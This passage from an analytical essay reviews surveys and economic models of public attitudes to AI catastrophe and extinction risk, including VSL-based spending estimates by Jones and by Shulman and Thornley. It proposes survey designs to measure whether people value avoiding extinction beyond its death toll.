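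Comparing AI with a different industry would also give a very different result. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes British nuclear limits under which a member of the public's risk of death is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. If we treated all AI development as a single plant, a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 would be just below the "unacceptable" limit but about 70 times the "broadly acceptable" one. Noetel may well be right that experts see far more risk than the public would tolerate, but the factor of 4,000 depends heavily on the choice of aviation as the comparison.

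Respondents probably weren't thinking of these numbers. Most people consider flying very safe, and they can say AI should be as safe without giving anything up. If they meant the standard literally, then by Noetel's comparison they would tolerate only a 1 in 200,000 risk of catastrophe by 2100 (2% divided by 4,000). The 0.5% risk left after the ten-year delay would be 1,000 times that limit, and a 1% risk would be 2,000 times it.

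Yet only half refused the 1% risk. Since 94% wanted AI to be as safe as aviation, at least 44% of the sample wanted that standard but did not refuse the risk. They may have been willing to relax the standard for a large enough reward. If so, the 94% figure reflects what people want when safety requires no sacrifice, and it should not be used as a limit on the risk they would accept.

### Choosing between safety and innovation

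In a *conjoint experiment*, people choose between packages whose features researchers vary at random, which shows how much each feature affects their choices. Researchers could use this method to study catastrophic risk by varying its probability, its death toll and whether humanity recovers. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used it to study regulation instead.

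In a December 2025 survey, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, relied on either government or companies, and was either national or international. Before each set of choices, respondents read a balanced account of the benefits and risks.

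Across all the countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. Who would regulate, and at what level, made only about a quarter as much difference. The 12 points somewhat understate the preference, because the goal couldn't affect people's choices when both proposals shared it. If the researchers assigned goals independently, about half of the pairs shared a goal, and people chose the safety proposal about 62% of the time in the other half.

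This preference is clear but not overwhelming. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India, while the Chinese result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). In Noetel's survey, 72% of Australians chose managing risks over driving innovation, but they were asked about that choice in isolation. The choice between packages is probably a better guide to how people would weigh safety against other features of a real policy.

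Still, respondents might have taken "safety" to mean many things, such as protection from unfair dismissal by an algorithm or from police surveillance. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as riskier, less predictable and more likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. But the proposals didn't state a probability of disaster or a number of deaths, so respondents could choose safety without considering a catastrophe.

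In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) varied the severity of the harm more directly by asking 400 American voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, from biased algorithms to the collapse of civilization. Both groups rated existential risks as less likely but more damaging than economic or ethical ones. Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did, and more of them wanted to slow AI development.

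Asking people to rate likelihood and impact separately is an improvement, because a low level of concern could mean that they think a disaster is unlikely or that they don't think it would be very bad. But respondents didn't have to give anything up to reduce the risks. A high impact rating for civilizational collapse also doesn't show whether people were thinking of the deaths or of what would be lost afterwards, and a collapse might not lead to extinction because humanity could recover.

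### Agreeing that extinction should be a priority

In 2023, AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization. The statement began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples of comparable risks. That June, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults whether they agreed with the statement. After adjusting the results to represent the population, it estimated that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed.

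Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed with the statement might not support specific policies to carry it out. The statement also doesn't mention what else the money or attention could achieve. As with the general surveys on extinction, people can easily call something a priority when they don't have to rank it against healthcare or education.

Based on the same respondents' answers, an estimated 68% of Americans worried "only a little bit" or not at all about AI's negative effects on their daily lives. At least 27% must therefore have agreed with the statement while worrying little about such effects. This is reasonable if they thought extinction was unlikely or didn't think of it as part of daily life.

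An Australian survey in early 2024 found even more agreement. Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024), in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, reported that 80% wanted the prevention of "catastrophic risks" from advanced AI to be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. However, the statement in the survey was about extinction, which differs from a catastrophe that kills a million people and leaves the rest of humanity alive.

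### Asking how likely a catastrophe is

People's estimates of the risk from AI depend greatly on how the question is asked. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans to choose from a list of phrases, an estimated 66% thought extinction from AI was "not at all likely". When it asked for a percentage in its June survey, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 15%. The average was higher, at 26%, because some people gave very high figures, but the most common answer was about 1%.

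These results are hard to reconcile, because if views hadn't changed between the surveys, at least 16% of people would have both called extinction "not at all likely" and put its chance at about 15% or more. People's estimates of that chance are probably as rough as their estimates for extinction from any cause.

In October 2025, a quarter of 3,543 Australians polled said that AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years, up from 20% in 2023, according to Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025). In the United States, about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). A person who says there is a risk could mean a chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2, and could think either worth taking.

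Some pollsters also combine extinction with other outcomes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event answered a question adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers had estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, while the Harvard audience's median before the event was between 40% and 60%. People who attend an event about existential risk are likely to be unusually concerned about it, so the audience's answers are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

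Combining extinction and permanent loss of control in one survey question is a problem even with a representative sample. If AI took permanent control of the world but let people live, humanity would lose its power to shape the future, though no one would have to die. Someone who cared only about deaths would consider this far less bad than extinction, but the question allows only one answer for both.

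### General worries about AI

General questions about AI's risks and benefits are even weaker evidence of attitudes to catastrophe. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that when Australians had to say which outweighed the other, 52% chose the risks in 2024 and 64% did in 2026. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports a figure of 65% from a later survey.

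This is a substantial change, but the respondents may not have been thinking about disasters. In the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), the main concerns were jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. That survey took place at about the same time as the Lowy Institute's, but only 46% of respondents said the risks outweighed the benefits. Differences in the questions or the samples could explain the gap, so neither figure is a precise measure of opposition to AI.

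People also distinguish between risks to society and risks to themselves. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults. On a five-point scale, 48.6% chose one of the two highest ratings for AI's risk to society, but only 24.1% did so for the risk to "you personally". So at least 24% rated AI as highly risky for society but not for themselves.

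That would be an odd view for someone who mainly feared extinction in the near future, which would kill them too. These respondents were more likely thinking of harms that mostly fall on other people, such as the loss of jobs they don't hold. Someone who rates the risk to society as high may not be thinking of their own death.

### Why appeals about extinction do badly

Campaigners have a practical reason to ask which risks move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

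Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. On average, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

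Existential risk came fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract calls it the worst theme "across all demographics". Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message can change a theme's score a lot. Mental health would have scored about zero without one unpopular message about a chatbot therapist. The scores are also relative, so existential risk could come last even if people found its messages fairly persuasive.

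Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers they have never experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to AI. The first explanation also fits poorly with their results, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, even though such weapons are at least as obvious a reminder of death.

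Weapons of mass destruction are more familiar than AI, and people may find it easier to believe that governments can control them. If respondents thought extinction from AI was unlikely, or that a petition couldn't prevent it, they had good reason to prefer another message, however terrible they thought extinction would be. A message can therefore fail to mobilize people who would strongly object to even a small risk of extinction.

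### What each study asks about

The table compares the questions in these studies. In the third column, "no" means the researchers didn't vary a stated number of deaths. The last column shows whether the outcome would kill the respondent. This is often unclear because the question covers a long period or doesn't define the disaster.

| Study | Outcome described | Do death tolls vary? | Is extinction set against near-extinction? | Is the respondent's own death included? |
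|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noetel, aviation question | AI at least as safe as commercial aviation | No | No | Unclear |
| Noetel, delay and 1% questions | "Catastrophic" risk, with stated probabilities | No | No | Unclear |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Regulation aimed at safety or innovation | No | No | No |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 18 harms, from bias to civilizational collapse | No, though severity does | No | Unclear |
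| Rethink Priorities | Human extinction from AI | No | No | Only if it happens in their lifetime |
| Noetel and colleagues | Extinction, reported as "catastrophic risks" | No | No | Only if it happens in their lifetime |
| Roy Morgan | Human extinction within 20 years | No | No | Yes, for most people |
| The Express Tribune | AI destroying humanity | No | No | Unclear |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No | No | Not necessarily |
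| Lowy Institute | General risks and benefits to society | No | No | No |
| Eom and colleagues | General risks to society and to "you personally" | No | No | Personal risk, but not specifically death |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Messages on six themes, including existential risk | No, the theme varies | No | Unclear |

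## How much aversion to extinction do these AI studies measure?

Someone who would pay to prevent an AI catastrophe could be protecting their own survival, the people they love, the lives of strangers, or humanity's future. Only concern for humanity's future counts as an extinction premium. None of these surveys measured it, because none separated it from the other three motives.

### Four reasons to pay

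Suppose Dana and Omar would each give up $3,000 a year to remove a small risk of an AI catastrophe, for the following reasons.

| | Own survival | Loved ones | Strangers | Humanity's future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | $1,500 | $1,400 | $100 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Omar | $600 | $700 | $500 | $1,200 | $3,000 |

A researcher who asks only for the total can't tell Dana and Omar apart, even by surveying thousands more people. The researcher has to vary the catastrophe, because different catastrophes threaten different things.

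| Catastrophe | Own survival | Loved ones | Strangers | Humanity's future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accidents kill 1,000 people a year | Hardly | Hardly | Yes | No |
| AI soon kills 80% of people, and humanity recovers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
| AI soon kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI kills everyone 200 years from now | No | Only descendants | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes permanent control but lets people live | No | No | No | Yes |

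A respondent who reads only the word "catastrophe" could have any of these in mind.

### Refusing a risk out of self-interest

People can refuse even a small risk of extinction without caring about humanity's future. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025) considers a technology that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. The largest risk worth taking depends on how quickly extra income loses value. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, the limit is 33%. If extra income loses value faster than that, the limit falls to 2% or less.

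The limit is lower because people who already live well gain little from more consumption and would rather have more years to enjoy what they have. If AI also halved death rates, even very risk-averse people would accept a risk of about 25%, because they would be exchanging one danger to their lives for another. Jones writes, "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." Jones's model treats extinction as another way for each person to die, so it includes no extinction premium.

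The same reasoning applies to the half of respondents in Noetel's Australian survey who refused a 1% catastrophic risk. A selfish person who believed the promise of 20 more years of life should probably have accepted the risk, but one who expected AI to bring only higher incomes might reasonably have refused.

### Multiplying $10 million by 1%

Value-of-life calculations make the role of self-interest explicit. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, starts with a VSL of $10 million, close to the figures that US agencies use. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth

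$10 million × 1% = $100,000 per person

This amount is more than annual GDP per person in the United States, which is about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year.

That sum covers only a person's own survival. If Dana and Omar had in mind a 1% risk over 20 years, their $3,000 a year would be less than they should pay for themselves alone under this calculation. Only a survey answer well above $5,000 would suggest that an average person had any motive beyond their own survival. The calculation is a rough guide, because a 1% risk is about 100 times as large as the risks researchers usually use to estimate the VSL, and few people could pay 100 times as much to avoid it.

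Jones then asks how much society should spend on prevention. In the main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's entire GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, even if future generations are given no weight.

To include future generations, Jones adds a future population as large as today's and values each of these lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40. The future population is therefore worth twice as much as everyone now alive, which triples the total at stake and raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

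Jones calls this a "quite limited degree of altruism", but it amounts to an extinction premium of 16.6 billion deaths. Jones chose it as a cautious illustration and did not derive it from anyone's answers. Anyone who placed this premium on extinction and counted every death equally would find extinction uniquely bad in both Parfit's original comparison and the 80% version, provided they expected the survivors to recover. Fewer than a quarter of the British and American participants found it uniquely bad without a reminder about the future. The premium is far smaller than Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives.

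Spending less than doubles when the value at stake triples, because each further dollar removes less risk and means giving up more valuable consumption. The level of spending a person supports is therefore a poor measure of their premium. But the premium can decide whether to spend anything at all. In a simplified version of Jones's model, prevention is worthwhile if

effectiveness of spending × value of the lives it could save > 1

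The product is 3 in the main example. If spending could remove at most a tenth of the risk instead of half, the product would fall to 0.6, and a society that ignored future generations should spend nothing. Tripling the value at stake raises the product to 1.8, so some spending becomes worthwhile. When Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, spending nothing was the best policy in 33.1% of them if future generations were ignored and in 15.0% if they were counted.

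In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides on Jones's paper, Lashkari asks whether human extinction is equal to the death of all individuals. Jones assumes that it is in the paper's main example.

### Paying for safety and paying for the future

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out the extinction premium in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations don't matter at all. They avoid relying on the loss of humanity's future partly because many people don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss. They also argue that if it were, governments would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

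They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, or five-ninths of a population of nine billion. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At a cautious value of $7 million per statistical life, this is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting for a ten-year wait. They estimate that the necessary measures would cost less than $400 billion.

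If the catastrophe were certain to kill everyone instead of five-ninths of people, the same calculation would make preventing it 1.8 times as valuable. It would also kill 1.8 times as many people, so the extinction premium is zero.

Shulman and Thornley would still let governments spend money on humanity's future, as long as citizens were willing to pay for it. They use the term *altruistic willingness to pay* for the amount people would give to uphold their moral commitments. Their main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilization. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

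The $5 is hypothetical, but surveys could usefully ask whether people would pay for a refuge without expecting a place in it. A refuge would save hardly any of the people alive today, so those who said yes must mostly want to protect humanity's future. Researchers would still have to check that respondents weren't hoping to get in.

Separating the four motives also matters for policy, because there is an argument for excluding concern for strangers who are also taxpayers. Ana may care about Ben's safety, but if his taxes pay for a safety measure, she should also care about the money he loses. If officials add Ana's concern for Ben's safety to what Ben would pay himself, but ignore her concern for his finances, they will buy more safety than either of them wants. Shulman and Thornley accept this argument for benefits to people alive today but point out that future generations don't pay for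 today's refuges, though they might pay some of the cost if the government borrowed the money. A single figure for avoiding "catastrophe" could therefore mislead officials even if it were accurate, since they might want to count concern for the future but not concern for other taxpayers.

### Individual death and the end of a family line

Some economists build the difference between death and extinction into their models. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, assume that each person faces a yearly risk m of dying individually and a yearly risk M that humanity goes extinct. The chance of surviving t years is then

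(1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t

A selfish person has no reason to distinguish the two risks, because the same increase in either one shortens their expected life by about the same amount.

People who care about their descendants may be more averse to extinction than to a comparable number of individual deaths, because births can replace family members who die individually, but nobody can have children after extinction. If births exactly replace deaths, m drops out of the calculation and only M matters. This greater aversion to extinction may come from love for their own family line rather than concern for humanity.

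This result depends on births rising to make up for extra deaths. If the birth rate is fixed and every descendant counts, a higher m makes the family smaller every year, which lowers its expected welfare as much as an equal rise in M would. The difference reappears if people care about their descendants' average welfare instead of the total.

Growiec and Prettner also find that people who take extinction risk seriously have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. If other threats carry a 1% risk of extinction every year, humanity can expect to last about another 100 years. At 0.1%, it can expect about 1,000, so preventing an AI catastrophe saves a much longer future. Someone who would pay little to prevent that catastrophe may value humanity's survival highly but doubt that humanity will survive the other threats.

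*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the same two economists, considers a benevolent planner who chooses for humanity as a whole. Extinction eliminates all the welfare that people would have had later. If the planner counts only average welfare, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people without making the survivors poorer is no loss, so the whole badness of extinction is a premium over near-extinction. If the planner counts total welfare, the deaths are a loss too.

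The planner also discounts the future. In the paper's main example, welfare counts for 3% less with each year of delay, so welfare a century away counts for about a twentieth as much as welfare today, and welfare a thousand years away counts for less than a trillionth as much. The planner is therefore mostly protecting people alive now and their near descendants.

In this example, AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year. The planner would accept the AI if the immediate risk of extinction were at most 0.28%, or if extinction were certain but at least 196 years away. The two limits are equivalent because discounted welfare after year 196 is about 0.28% of the total. A planner who accepts certain extinction in 196 years in return for faster growth must give little weight to humanity's long-term future. The 0.28% limit is low mainly because additional wealth soon adds little to welfare in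 this model.

The two economists recognize that society may be more averse to extinction than individuals are to their own deaths. They suggest that any extra weight people systematically give to extinction risk would add to the discount rate. But when the rate rises from 3% to 5%, the tolerable immediate risk stays at about 0.28%, and the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction moves from 196 years away to 118. A higher discount rate is therefore a poor way to represent an extinction premium, which should make the planner postpone extinction.

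### Three risks with the same danger to each person

To measure the premium, researchers could hold personal risk and expected deaths fixed and vary who dies together and whether anyone is left. Consider three risks to a world of 8.3 billion people:

| Risk | Each person's risk | Expected deaths | Spread of possible death tolls (standard deviation) | Value of removing it, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
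| **Separate:** everyone independently has a 1% chance of dying | 1% | 83 million | 9,000 | $100,000 |
| **Near-extinction:** a 1.25% chance that a random 80% die | 1% | 83 million | 740 million | $100,000 |
| **Extinction:** a 1% chance that everyone dies | 1% | 83 million | 830 million | $100,000 |

The last column uses Jones's $10 million VSL, which values only each person's own risk and so gives the same price for all three.

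Suppose someone would pay $2,000 a year to remove the separate risk, $2,100 to remove the near-extinction risk and $2,900 to remove the extinction risk. The $100 difference between the first two amounts suggests they would pay extra to avoid deaths happening together. The $800 difference between the last two reflects the finality of extinction and any dislike of its slightly wider spread.

The spread in deaths probably explains little of the $800. It grows by about 740 million from the separate risk to near-extinction, but by only about 90 million more from near-extinction to extinction. If the first increase accounts for $100, the second would proportionally account for about $12.

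Even someone with a γ of 2, for whom badness rises with the square of the death toll, would judge the extinction risk only 1.25 times as bad as the near-extinction risk, but the near-extinction risk 80 times as bad as the separate one. So if a large gap appears only between near-extinction and extinction, the spread can't be the main reason for it.

These questions could also detect much smaller premiums than Parfit's comparison could. Schubert and colleagues' comparison would miss any premium below about five billion deaths. With these questions, an impartial person who counted every death equally and placed a premium of 830 million deaths on extinction would pay 10% more to remove the extinction risk than the near-extinction risk. Self-interest would shrink that gap, so if half of someone's payment was for their own survival, a 10% gap would imply a premium of 20%.

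Grief could hide the premium altogether. Suppose someone has ten close friends and relatives and thinks losing one of them is a tenth as bad as dying. Under the separate risk, the grief they can expect is about as bad as another 1% chance of dying. Under near-extinction, it is as bad as another 0.2% chance, because they would probably die too. Under extinction, they would have no time to grieve. If this person cared only about dying and grieving, they would find the separate risk twice as bad as the extinction risk.

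Researchers could deal with both problems by adding a version in which all three risks lie 200 years in the future. Respondents and everyone they know would be dead by then, so any payment would have to be for strangers, descendants or humanity's future. Comparing these answers with those about risks today would also help show how much of people's concern is personal.

A brief search found no study that compares these three risks, for AI or any other hazard. The disasters in Itaoka and colleagues' survey left nearly everyone alive, and Schubert and colleagues' comparison did not involve probabilities or payments. In laboratory games such as those in *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, "extinction" ends only the player's own earnings.

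An informal blog questionnaire, *Brief survey*, asks what share of their income people would give up to avoid dying in ten years, and what share they would give up to prevent human extinction in ten, 100 or 1,000 years. It comes closer to measuring aversion to extinction because the longer periods largely remove self-interest. But it doesn't ask about a catastrophe that leaves survivors, so the answers would still combine concern for those who die with concern for the future that would be lost.

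### What could spoil the comparison

Psychic numbing could hide an extra aversion to extinction, because someone who feels equally horrified by 6.6 billion deaths and 8.3 billion may offer the same amount to prevent either.

Respondents who overlook small differences in probability could also create a false premium. The near-extinction risk is 1.25 times as likely as the extinction risk, which exactly offsets its lower death toll. A respondent who treats 1% and 1.25% as the same will find extinction 25% worse just because it kills more people, which would look like a premium of about two billion deaths. Asking the same questions about the passengers on a ship would show how often people make this mistake, since the loss of the ship would not end humanity.

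The separate risk raises a different problem because it would almost certainly kill about 83 million people, while the other two would probably kill nobody. Respondents who treat a 1% chance as zero would pay far more to remove the separate risk than either of the others, however bad they thought extinction would be.

Larger probabilities would make the risks harder to dismiss but money a worse measure. Avoiding a 1% risk is already worth more than a year's income to many people, who might offer all they can afford in every case. Making each risk a hundred times smaller would reduce the VSL price to $1,000, but people may ignore such small chances. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) suggests that ignoring small chances is one reason the amounts people offer in many surveys depend too little on the size of the risk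 reduction.

One way around this is to ask people to trade risks instead of money, as Chilton and colleagues did with causes of death. Researchers could ask what chance of extinction would be as bad as a 1.25% chance of losing 80% of humanity, with both risks 200 years away. Someone who counts only deaths should say 1%. Someone who says 0.5% would be treating extinction as twice as bad as its death toll alone would make it.

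Wording also affects people's answers. Kjær and Nielsen (2016) asked people what they would pay for public safety measures, and described the same benefits in different ways. Support was much stronger when the descriptions gave the number of deaths avoided instead of the equivalent reduction in risk, and people who were less comfortable with numbers were more easily influenced by the wording. The description of each of the three risks should therefore give both the personal risk and the expected deaths.

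It is harder to avoid influencing people's views of the future. Researchers have to explain that humanity recovers from near-extinction and that nobody lives after extinction, or respondents may misunderstand the choice. But this explanation also reminds respondents of the future, and a similar reminder changed many people's answers in Schubert and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could give everyone a short factual description, then randomly choose half to also read equally long arguments about the victims and the future. They should report the premium for both groups.

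### Should policy include a premium that appears only after a reminder?

If people showed no premium at first but a large one after a reminder, officials would have to decide which answer to use.

The case for the later answer is that people can't value something they haven't thought about. A survey about a new medicine is more useful if respondents know its side effects. The loss of humanity's future is likewise a consequence of extinction, and people who overlook it may give an answer they would reject on reflection. Shulman and Thornley think that people who care about the long-term future should try to persuade the public, and that governments should pay for whatever the public then supports. They cite the effects of the reminder and of a description of a wonderful future as grounds for optimism. They also point out that environmentalism grew from a fringe movement into a major moral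 priority in about six decades.

However, whoever writes a reminder also chooses which facts to emphasize. A paragraph about children who need medical care now might shrink the premium as easily as a paragraph about future generations enlarges it. If officials used whichever answer followed the most persuasive wording, survey designers would have great influence over public spending. Most of the taxpayers funding the policy would not have read the reminder, and they might reasonably object to paying for a preference they had never expressed.

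A democratic government has good reason to act on people's views if campaigners have convinced them over several years and they still support the spending after hearing opposing arguments and learning what it will cost them. The existing experiments show only that a few sentences can change how people compare two disasters, not that the change lasts or that people would pay higher taxes because of it. Coleman and colleagues found that people's priorities moved very little even after a much longer lesson, although that lesson was about probabilities, not the future.

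For now, it is better to leave the premium out of the main estimate and show its effect separately. Governments could still justify acting on AI risk, since Jones finds strong reasons to spend more even without counting future generations, as do Shulman and Thornley. The choice matters more for refuges and other projects that would do little for people alive today, because nearly all public support for them would have to come from the premium.
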